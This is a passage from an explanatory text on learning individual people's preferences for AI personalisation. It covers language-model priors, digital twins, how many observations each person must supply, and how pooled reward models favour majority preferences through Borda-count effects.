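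Measured by log-loss, the prior was worth about 6 surveyed people for Chinese car buyers, 7 for American car buyers, 10 for Swiss trips, 12 for credit cards, 18 for both London trips and electric cars, and 38 for beer. Measured by accuracy, it was worth at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432.

A prior can be worth a few people by this measure and still predict poorly. For Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior had a slightly worse log-loss than the uninformed one. It was worth six people only because hierarchical models fitted to smaller surveys were badly overconfident.

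The researchers also combined the language model's weights with the hierarchical model's covariances. Before the system observed any choices, this changed accuracy by at most two points, so the shortfall of the language model's prior came mainly from its weights. Once a survey had 25 people, its own average weights were at least about as good as the language model's on every dataset. The covariances mattered more after the system observed several choices, because they let evidence about one weight improve the estimate of another. With them, the language model's prior ended up with accuracy within about one point of the hierarchical model's on four datasets.

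The prior's advantage also shrinks quickly as the person makes choices. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior was just as accurate after a single choice. A new company could therefore use a language model for its first customers but should switch to population data once it has a few dozen records.

### Stated ranges that are too narrow

A prior needs a spread as well as a centre, and language models are poor at supplying the spread. Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range for each amount on the Swiss trips. Over six choices, log-loss fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 when they used these ranges as stated, but from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread they adopted instead. They had to make the stated ranges about 16 times wider before the system learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread.

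Asking the language model eight times and using the spread of its answers did not solve the problem, and log-loss after six choices was 0.77. The spread comes from randomness in how the model generates answers, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about the traveller.

Under the shrinkage formula, this error gives a customer's own answers too little weight. In the earlier example with Ines, four answers were enough to give a customer's own average half the weight. If the site used a standard deviation across customers that was 16 times too small, it would need 1,024 answers. Suppose a language model guesses that Ines would pay 15 euros to save an hour because her profile says she is a student. She would actually pay 50, and her first four answers average 50. Those answers would raise the site's estimate to 32.50 euros with the correct standard deviation, but only to 15.14 euros with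 the one that is too small.

### Learning from examples or a written summary

A language model can also do the inference itself. In the simplest version, the prompt lists the person's past choices and the model predicts the next one. When Arcanjo and colleagues tried this, it was never significantly better than updating an explicit prior, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. But their model had no special training for the task.

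*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides that training. Each training example contains a few choices by one user, followed by a new question with two possible answers. Training makes the answer the user preferred more likely relative to the other. Because users differ, the model does better if it uses the choices in the prompt as well as what most users like. This is a form of meta-learning, like Cai and colleagues' method, but a new user's choices only enter the prompt and do not change the model's parameters.

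There is no separate value model. The score of an answer y comes from the language model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave it before this training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if the training made it more likely for someone with these choices.

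Data from real users are expensive to collect, so Singh and colleagues trained on data from invented users. For general questions, they created descriptions of 1,500 users from combinations of age, gender and location, and had a language model label each user's preferences. When a description did not settle a choice, the labelling model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that it would make the same choice next time. This reduced the average entropy of a choice from 0.92 bits to 0.19, which is about the entropy when someone makes the same choice 97 per cent of the time. Real people are less consistent, as the small test with repeated comparisons of chatbot answers showed.

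In tests with invented users and a language model as judge, FSPO's answers beat the original model's 83 per cent of the time. A version that writes a description of the user before answering won 90 per cent of the time, nearly as often as a model given the true description. IPO, a standard preference-training method, won 72 per cent of the time. If IPO saw none of the user's choices, about two thirds of FSPO's gain over the original model required no information about the person.

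Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who labelled some pairs of answers and judged new answers to 11 questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers in 68 per cent of comparisons with the original model and 72 per cent of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on a variety of answers from the invented data. Training on invented users can therefore help real ones. But the study did not test FSPO with another participant's choices, which would have shown how much of its success came from using the person's own. The researchers also avoided questions about values and kept to matters such as travel.

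In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe PLUS, a method that trains one model to summarise a user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations in writing, and a reward model to score answers using that summary. The two models learn together. The reward model was 11 to 77 per cent more accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives everyone the same scores. This comparison measures what the system gains from information about the person, although the gain will be larger in datasets where users disagree more.

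Answers based on PLUS summaries also won 72 per cent of comparisons with the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no information about the user. Users can read and correct a written summary, though it may state private traits that they never disclosed.

### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

A simulator answers questions as a particular person would, without a value model. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024). They used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, politics and trust, and turned the answers of 93,279 respondents into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 test respondents, a language model received up to 200 of the person's statements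 and predicted their answers to other questions. One version of the test grouped similar answers, and a harder version kept them separate.

| Basis of the prediction | Grouped answers | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
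| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small language model trained on other respondents | 74.7% | 60.6% |

On the grouped answers, GPT-4o was almost nine points more accurate with 200 statements about the person than with no information. But it did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the person and always gives the most common answer. None of the ten language models that Jiang and colleagues tested without extra training beat that rule. The rule has the advantage of using other people's answers to the question being predicted.

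Accuracy on one subject can also be a misleading guide to how much statements about a person improve a model's predictions. GPT-4o correctly predicted 79 per cent of answers about happiness and well-being, but it did just as well without the statements. On religious values, the statements raised its accuracy from 37 to 73 per cent.

The respondents' records contained more information than GPT-4o could use. A small language model trained on 1,600 people's answers to each question did almost ten points better than always guessing the most common answer. It needed other people's records to learn which answers go together. These results date from 2024, and newer models do better on a similar task.

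### Interviews and digital twins

Interviews give a model more information about a person than survey statements do. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality test and several economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then put each person's transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model.

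| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a different figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the simulations reached 85 per cent of participants' own consistency. By the current figures, giving everybody the most common answer would reach 59.3/79.5 = 75 per cent, so 85 per cent does not by itself show a detailed likeness. A better measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and people's own consistency a method closes. Demographics close 5 per cent of it, and the interview and survey together close 67 per cent, so the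 simulations do capture a good deal about individuals.

The gains did not extend to choices with money at stake. In games where participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players also behaved more like earnings maximisers than the real players did. What people say about themselves may therefore predict their other statements much better than it predicts what they do.

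Researchers call a simulation built from one person's data a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins' average accuracy was 72 per cent, which is 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. The test compared the twins with random guessing, so it doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

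*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this on the same data. Twins given a person's full record scored 0.748, twins given only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. This rewards cautious guesses, since always choosing the middle would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale.

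A second measure, the correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question, shows whether the twins identify who scores higher than whom. In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), this correlation averaged only 0.197. On closeness, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, so hundreds of personal answers raised the score by little more than 0.01.

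Kinzinger and Hartmann built their own twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They tried 60 combinations of language model, amount of information and prompt design on 183 questions the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, again measured by closeness, and the best correlation was 0.59. That correlation shows that the twins did not just give everyone the average answer, but it could still come partly from differences between groups, such as old and young people. The panel also covers work, family and household equipment, so some answers may be facts that follow from other facts about a person and have little to do with values.

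With all the available information, the model was more accurate when it received a person's past answers as a dialogue than as a summary. This suggests that an ordinary summary discards information about the person. It doesn't contradict the results for PLUS, which trains its model to write useful summaries.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) proposes a test of whether digital twins can reduce the amount of human data researchers need to collect. The paper treats a twin's answer as a prediction to combine with real answers, as Agentic-Priors does with its starting guess.

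### When a group label stands in for the person

Demographic information is legitimate evidence if the system gives it the right weight. A language model is *stereotyping* if it exaggerates the differences between groups or underestimates how much people within a group differ. The ticket site's business customers would pay 36 euros on average to save an hour, and its other customers would pay 28. Predicting the right average for each group gives an expected squared error of 88, compared with 100 for predicting the overall average of 30 for everyone. If a language model makes the difference three times too large and predicts 48 and 24, the error rises to 136. If the model more than doubles the difference, the site would get a lower error by predicting 30 for everyone. Such exaggeration could explain why profiles sometimes lowered accuracy in the Agentic-Priors tests, although Arcanjo and colleagues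 did not test this explanation.

The digital-twin studies found signs of both faults. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* identified five distortions, including demographic stereotyping, and that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. For instance, if a conservative supports one typically liberal policy, the simulation is likely to predict that they oppose it. Adding the interview and survey removed about 60 per cent of this distortion and restored 57 per cent of the missing variation.

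The wording of the request also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four language models in three ways. They told the model that the user came from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. With GPT-5.4, mentioning the user's country closed 2 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the real answers from people in that country. Role-play closed 9 per cent and prediction closed 21 per cent. Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models.

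The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, where countries have well-known reputations, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. The study compared models with whole countries, so even a perfect result would not show that a model could predict how one Egyptian's values differ from another's.

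## How many observations each person must supply

How much data each person must supply depends on whether the goal is to estimate what the ticket site's customers prefer on average, how their preferences vary, or what Marta in particular values. A million short histories can describe the population precisely and still leave Marta's own values uncertain.

### One choice or two

Suppose a company's chatbot offers every user a short and a long answer, and half the users choose the short one. Each user may choose the short answer half the time, or half the users may always choose it while the others never do. With one choice per user, the company can't tell these two possibilities apart, however many users it has, because both produce an even split.

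A second choice from each user distinguishes them. If everyone chooses the short answer half the time, a quarter of users pick it twice, a quarter never pick it and half pick it once. If users divide into two camps, nobody picks it once. In general, if m is the average probability of choosing the short answer and s is the share of users who pick it once in two choices, the variance of that probability across users is

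m(1 − m) − s/2

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 when everyone is alike and 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for the two camps. A company that wants to know only how often its users choose the short answer doesn't need a second choice from each user. One choice from each of a million users gives that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use a similar example with coins to show how population data can correct an estimate based on one person's record. If each user chooses twice and half of all users pick the short answer exactly once, almost everyone's probability of picking it must be close to 0.5. A user who picks it both times therefore probably has a probability close to 0.5 too, even though her own record suggests that she always picks it.

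### Learning how people vary

Tian and his co-authors studied the general case, in which many people each make t independent choices between the same two options. Each person has their own fixed probability p of choosing the first option, and the aim is to estimate how p varies across the population.

The error here is the *earth mover's distance* between the true probabilities and the estimated ones. We calculate it by sorting the true probabilities, sorting the same number of estimated ones, and averaging the gaps between the two lists. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which everyone's true probability is 0.5. An estimate that puts everyone at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, while one that puts half the people at 0 and half at 1 has an error of 0.5.

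The obvious method is to use each person's observed rate as the estimate of their true probability. If everyone's true probability is 0.5 and each person makes four choices, the observed rates range from 0 to 1, and the error is about 0.19. With sixteen choices each, it is about 0.10. The error is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of choices per person. Adding people doesn't reduce it, because each new person's rate is as noisy as everyone else's.

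A better method uses the fact that someone who picks the first option with probability p picks it k times in a row with probability pᵏ. The share of people who do so therefore estimates the average of pᵏ across the population, called the kth *moment*. With t choices from each person, we can estimate the first t moments. Tian and colleagues then search by computer for a distribution with those moments. They proved that, with enough people, the method's error falls in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the number of choices per person halves the error.

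They also proved that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), however many people there are. The probability of any record of t choices is a polynomial in p of degree t or less, so the distribution of the data depends only on the first t moments of p. Two different populations can have the same first t moments, as the chatbot users in the earlier mixture example did with two choices each.

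The number of people required can be very large. In Tian and colleagues' bound, the error from having too few people grows as 3ᵗ/√n, where t is the number of choices observed per person and n is the number of people. Each additional choice per person therefore requires nine times as many people to keep that part of the bound the same. Vinayak and colleagues analysed maximum likelihood instead, which picks the distribution that makes the observed records most probable. Its error is of order 1/t while t is below some multiple of log n. For longer histories, up to a limit that depends on n, the error is of order 1/√(t log n), which is still smaller than the error from using each person's observed rate.

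These theorems describe how fast the error falls, but they are less useful for judging an estimate from two or three choices. The main term in Tian and colleagues' upper bound is π/t, which stays above 0.5 until each person has made seven choices. Guessing 0.5 for everybody already guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

Tian and colleagues extended their result to people who each have several probabilities, such as one for paying to save an hour and another for paying to avoid a change of trains. With enough customers and several choices of each kind, the ticket site could learn whether the same people tend to do both, even if the histories were too short to show which customers those were.

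### Why one person's rate stays uncertain

When we estimate a moment of the population, the noise in a million records averages out, but other people's records can't average out the noise in Marta's, because only her choices depend on her p. After t choices, her observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/t). At p = 0.5, that is 25 percentage points after four choices and 5 after a hundred.

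Partial pooling helps only to the extent that people are alike. If people's probabilities of choosing an option are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rate observed over four choices is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and even knowing the distribution exactly would reduce that error only to 17.

### Why average value needs more than one comparison

One choice from each user is enough to estimate how often users choose an option, but not how much they value it on average. Suppose that in one population every user chooses answer A over answer B with probability 0.55. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A is worth 0.2 more than B to each of them. In another population, three quarters of users choose A with probability 0.73, and the rest choose it with probability 0.01. A is worth 1.0 more than B to most of these users but 4.6 less to the others, so on average B is worth 0.4 more. In both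 populations, users choose A in 55 per cent of single comparisons.

A single value model fitted to everyone's data would rank A first in both populations, since A wins more often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If a population contains at least two types of user and the probability of choosing an option varies continuously with its value, no method can learn the ranking of options by average value from anonymous comparisons. Earlier papers proved narrower versions, including one for the Bradley–Terry model.

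However, if the differences in value are spread symmetrically around their average, the option that wins more single comparisons also has the higher average value. In the second population, a minority with strong preferences breaks this symmetry.

If each person makes a second comparison, we can estimate how much people differ. In the second population, 40 per cent of users would choose A both times. Subtracting the square of the overall rate gives 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.10, the variance of the choice probability across users, which would be zero if everyone were alike. Shirali and colleagues convert this into an approximate variance of the difference in value and use it to correct the training of a chatbot. In a simple simulation with three types of user, the corrected method favoured the options with the highest average value, while the uncorrected one favoured a compromise.

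But the variance does not show which side has the stronger preferences. In the second population above, the correction would raise A's estimated lead from 0.20 to 0.34, even though B has the higher average value. Two comparisons per person can therefore improve the estimate in some populations and make it worse in others.

If every type of user judges every pair, the average can be learned. Suppose three of four equally common types choose A with probability 0.73, and the fourth does so with probability 0.01. The probability that all four choose A is 0.73³ × 0.01 = 0.0039, and the probability that all four choose B is 0.27³ × 0.99 = 0.0195. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is the sum of the four types' differences in value between A and B. Dividing that sum by four gives the correct average, −0.40.

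This method uses only unanimous judgements, which make up 2.3 per cent of cases in the example. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, every method in a broad class that trains a chatbot directly on people's judgements must discard disagreements to reach the right answer. They suggest instead fitting a separate value model to each type and averaging them, which uses all the data but requires more computation for training and more storage.

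They tested the unanimous method on chatbot answers with three simulated types of people, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A value model trained on anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average in 89.6 per cent of test cases, compared with 93.9 per cent for one trained on unanimous judgements. The second model needed many more judgements, because for each pair the researchers kept drawing new ones from all three types until the three agreed.

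### How many repeats are enough

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao study how to rank options, such as chatbots, by average value across users and tasks. Each sampled user compares the same two options on the same task d times. If Δ is the smallest gap in average value between any two options, d must be of order log(1/Δ). Fewer repeats cannot guarantee the right ranking even with unlimited users, while this many can if there are enough users.

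To see why, let p be the probability that a user chooses A, and let q = 1 − p. The difference in value between A and B is the logarithm of p/q, which equals an infinite sum:

ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

One comparison per user is enough to estimate the average of the first term, two are enough for the first two terms, and so on. Leaving out the later terms causes a fixed error that adding more users does not reduce. In the population with the strongly opposed minority, the average of the first term is 0.10 in favour of A. The running total does not favour B until the twelfth term, because the later terms shrink very slowly for users who choose A one time in a hundred.

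If no user's preference exceeds a fixed strength, the later terms shrink geometrically. Each additional comparison per user reduces the error by at least a constant factor, so halving Δ requires only a fixed number of extra comparisons per user. It also requires roughly four times as many users in the most efficient methods.

The number of repeats also depends on how the system combines the answers. A natural method estimates each user's difference in value, caps it at the largest difference allowed and averages the results. The average is then too low, because a user whose true difference is at the cap sometimes gets an estimate below it but never one above it. This method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ would quadruple the number.

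One of the better methods replaces the logarithm with the difference between two harmonic sums (sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). For a user who chooses A three times out of four, it gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83 instead of ln 3 = 1.10. If the user chooses A all four times, it gives 2.08, whereas the logarithm is infinite. These values look too small for individual users, but averaging them over many users gives exactly the first four terms of the sum.

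Another method draws a random number of repeats for each user, usually small, and gives extra weight to the later terms to make up for the users who stop early. It needs only a constant number of comparisons per user on average, though a few users still have to answer many times. In simulations with gaps between 0.06 and 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Repeated answers must be independent, but someone who sees the same pair twice in a row may remember the first answer. Everyone must also choose with the same known consistency, which researchers cannot confirm from choices alone.

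Existing data fall well short of what the methods need. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and a user's votes would normally concern different questions and different pairs of chatbots.

### One person's values in several dimensions

So far each person has had a single unknown number for each pair of options. A value model usually has several, and each one adds to the number of observations the person must supply. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies this with an *ideal-point model*, which places the options and each person's ideal point in the same space of d features. The person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point. Unlike a weighted sum of the features, this model can represent someone who likes answers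 of about 200 words and dislikes both shorter and longer ones.

All users share one rule for measuring distance, which sets how much each feature matters and how the features interact. For d features, the rule contains d(d + 1)/2 numbers and each person's ideal point contains d. To find the minimum amount of data, Canal and colleagues assumed that people report exactly how much closer one option is to their ideal point than the other. Each answer then gives one equation. With ten features, the rule has 55 unknown numbers and the ideal point has ten, so a system with only one user needs at least 65 answers from that person.

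With K users, the cost of learning the shared rule is spread among them, and the average user must supply at least

d + d(d + 1)/(2K)

answers. For ten features and 100 users, this comes to 10.55. More users can reduce the 0.55 almost to zero, but the ten answers about a person's own ideal point have to come from that person. They must also concern options that differ in ten independent ways. Marta's six purchases all offered an hour for 20 euros, so by this count they amount to one answer.

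Ten answers are the minimum even when every answer is exact. People usually report only which option they prefer, and they are sometimes inconsistent, so a system needs more than ten in practice. Using fewer features lowers the minimum. A value model with five shared dimensions needs at least five independent answers per person, but it cannot represent anything a person cares about outside those five.

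Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, asked what can be learned when each person gives fewer than d answers. These are too few to locate anyone's ideal point, even if the shared rule is known. If the rule is unknown, the answers generally provide no information about it either, even with infinitely many people and exact answers. Each new person adds d unknown coordinates and at most d equations, so for any proposed rule we can choose an ideal point for each person that fits all of their answers.

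The result changes if the options fall into categories within which they differ in only a few ways. Suppose films have 50 features but comedies vary along only three dimensions. If users each compare a few comedies, their combined answers can determine the part of the shared rule that applies to comedies. With comparisons from enough other categories, Wang and colleagues can reconstruct the whole rule, but not each user's full ideal point.

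Hierarchical models can still predict a person's choices from so few answers, as in the Moral Machine study, because they use the population distribution to estimate the preferences those answers don't cover.

### Watching compared with asking

The minimum of d answers assumes that the questions differ in enough ways, which an observer can't control. Suppose the site has 100 purchases by Marta, and an hour cost 20 euros in half of them and 22 in the other half. If her true value is 30 euros, the standard error of the site's estimate is about 37 euros. If the second price had been 40 euros, the standard error would be about 4 euros. With the narrower range of prices, the site would need about 80 times as many purchases to be as accurate.

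*Optimal experimental design* is the statistical theory of how to choose such questions. A comparison is informative about a weight when the options differ on the corresponding feature and the person's choice is hard to predict. Summing this information over all the questions gives the *Fisher information*, a table that measures how precisely the answers determine each weight and each combination of weights. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the Fisher information. Accuracy therefore depends on which questions are asked as well as how many.

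How much information a set of options provides depends on the person's weights, which the system does not yet know. Schacht and colleagues therefore initially assume that the person is equally likely to choose any of the options. Their method then selects the sets of images that together provide the most information about the person's taste in style.

In one test, researchers simulated users by telling a language model to prefer a certain style, such as watercolour or cyberpunk, and having it repeatedly choose one of four images. The value models fitted to its choices predicted about 60 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level when the researchers reduced the number of training choices from 300 to 60, but it fell when the questions were random. Each simulated user had one clear style, so the test does not show how well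 the method would work for people with mixed tastes.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested UserAlign, a system that chooses which questions to ask, on real people. UserAlign starts with a pool of 20 written answers or 40 images for one request, such as what to cook for dinner. It keeps track of every value model that fits the user's choices so far. At each step, it asks the user to choose between the option that currently looks best and the one that might beat it by the most under any of those models. It stops when the second option is not meaningfully better under any remaining model.

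The researchers recruited 960 participants. Some played an invented person, and the rest followed their own preferences. The table covers the second group and gives the share of participants who preferred the system's final pick to the standard answer or image. Participants preferred an option picked at random from the pool to the standard one 44 per cent of the time for food and 42 per cent for images.

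| Task | Comparisons answered | UserAlign's questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

On food, UserAlign did about as well after five questions as random questioning did after ten. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the differences for images could easily be due to chance. The nine-point lead on food is also less than twice the standard error of that lead. The advantage was larger for participants playing a role, at 11 points after ten food questions and 8.5 after twenty image questions. This may be because people following a written description answer more consistently than people answering from their own taste.

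Consistency matters because UserAlign treats every answer as free of error and discards all value models that disagree with it, so one careless answer can rule out the user's true values. A more cautious version allows for mistakes and has a proven limit on the number of questions, but it needed many more questions in simulations. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task, which is more plausible for choosing dinner than for making a difficult moral choice.

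UserAlign also learns only enough to pick the best option from one pool. It has little need to ask about options it has already ruled out, so its questions may reveal little about how the user would choose among them. A system that must act for someone in new situations needs to ask questions that test the whole value model, which takes more of the person's time.

Both studies compared chosen questions with random ones, but even random questions vary more than many people's everyday choices. A commuter who chooses between the same two trains every morning supplies many observations of a single comparison. Someone who rarely takes the same route twice supplies many different comparisons, with few repeats of any of them.

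## How pooling favours majority preferences

Few people supply enough varied choices to outweigh what a system has learned from others, and it has learned mostly from people with common preferences. Complete pooling can therefore rank options in an order that suits the majority but harms the minority more than the majority benefits. Partial pooling gives each person their own estimate, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards values they do not hold.

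### Many weak preferences against a few strong ones

Suppose a chatbot company asks its users to choose between answers A and B. To 70 per cent of them, A is worth 1 unit more than B. To the other 30 per cent, B is worth 3 units more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users in the larger group choose A 73.1 per cent of the time, and users in the smaller group choose it 4.7 per cent of the time. The share of all comparisons that A wins is

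0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A single value model fitted to everyone's choices therefore gives A a 52.6 per cent chance of being chosen and a higher score than B. But B is worth 0.2 more on average, since the mean value of A minus B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Choices understate strong preferences because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who prefers B by 1 unit picks it 73 per cent of the time, and tripling that preference only raises the figure to 95 per cent.

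The average makes sense only if a unit of value means the same for both groups. As with Marta and Jonas, we cannot tell from choices whether one group cares more or compares more carefully. If the smaller group preferred B by 1 unit but was three times as careful, A would be ahead on average by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Anyone who says that pooling wronged the minority is assuming that the minority cares more, and the evidence for this has to come from a source other than the choices.

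*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

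Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters could also exaggerate their preferences to get their way, although the pooled model already gives them reasons to misreport them.

### How a pooled model ranks more than two options

With several options, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks them by *Borda count*, which is the average chance that an option beats another one when a random person compares them. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for reward models, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If û is the fitted value model, the best fit satisfies this equation for every option a:

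average over b of P(a over b) = average over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(û(a) − û(b)))

The left side is the Borda count of a, where comparing a with itself counts as one half. The right side increases with û(a), so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

If people differ from the average in the same random way on every option, this ranking matches the ranking by average value. Otherwise it can favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths. The first three rows of the table show how much each type of reader values each summary.

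| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average value and only one type prefers them, by a single unit. Their lead is tiny, but Halpern and colleagues point out that training a chatbot hard to produce high-scoring answers can turn even a small lead into a large change in what it writes.

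The ranking also depends on which options people compared. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of people are equally common. One type values the first answer at 6 and the second at 1, while the other values them at 3 and 9. The second answer has the higher average value and narrowly wins direct comparisons. If people also compare both answers with a third that both types value at 2, the first beats it 86 per cent of the time and the second only 63 per cent. The pooled model then ranks the first answer top, even though neither type's values have changed. Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer, and each version is another answer for the others to be compared against.

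Shirali and colleagues found the same effects in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each answer. Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value; Republicans ranked it first and people with neither leaning ranked it second. Shifting a fifth of the comparisons from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

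Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20 per cent of 1,519 survey questions and the top answer for 9 per cent. These figures come from treating everyone with the same political leaning as a single type and calculating the comparisons from survey answers. The problem can therefore arise with realistic opinions, but the figures do not measure how often it affects actual reward models.

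The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each option. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model that can only score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

Many companies also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. With enough raters, the 52.6 per cent for A in the first example is recorded as unanimous support for A. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The votes of the 30 per cent have no effect on the comparison between A and B.

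### When shrinkage makes an estimate worse

Let θ be a person's true value, measured from the population mean. If their n answers average ȳ, partial pooling gives the estimate Bȳ, where B is the shrinkage weight from the hierarchical model. The expected squared error has one part from noise in the answers and another from the pull towards the mean:

B²σ²/n + (1 − B)²θ²

Without pooling, the error is σ²/n. Partial pooling is therefore worse for this person if

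(1 − B)²θ² > (1 − B²)σ²/n

Dividing both sides by (1 − B)² and substituting B = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) gives

θ² > 2τ² + σ²/n

In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) prove the same condition without assuming that the population or the noise is normal. In the earlier example about the value of an hour, τ is 1, σ is 2 and each customer gives four answers. Shrinkage then hurts anyone more than √3 (about 1.73) from the mean, which is about 8 per cent of a normal population. With a mean of 30 euros and a standard deviation of 10, these are the customers who would pay less than 12.70 euros or more than 47.30 to save an hour.

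The last two columns of the table show the expected squared error for a customer who is 3 units above the mean and would pay 60 euros.

| Answers | Distance beyond which shrinkage hurts | Share of customers affected | Error, partial pooling | Error, no pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1% | 5.92 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 36 | 1.45 | 15% | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Longer histories increase the share of people whom shrinkage hurts but make the harm much smaller. Complete pooling, which uses one model for everybody, would give this customer an error of 9 in every row, so partial pooling is still far better for her.

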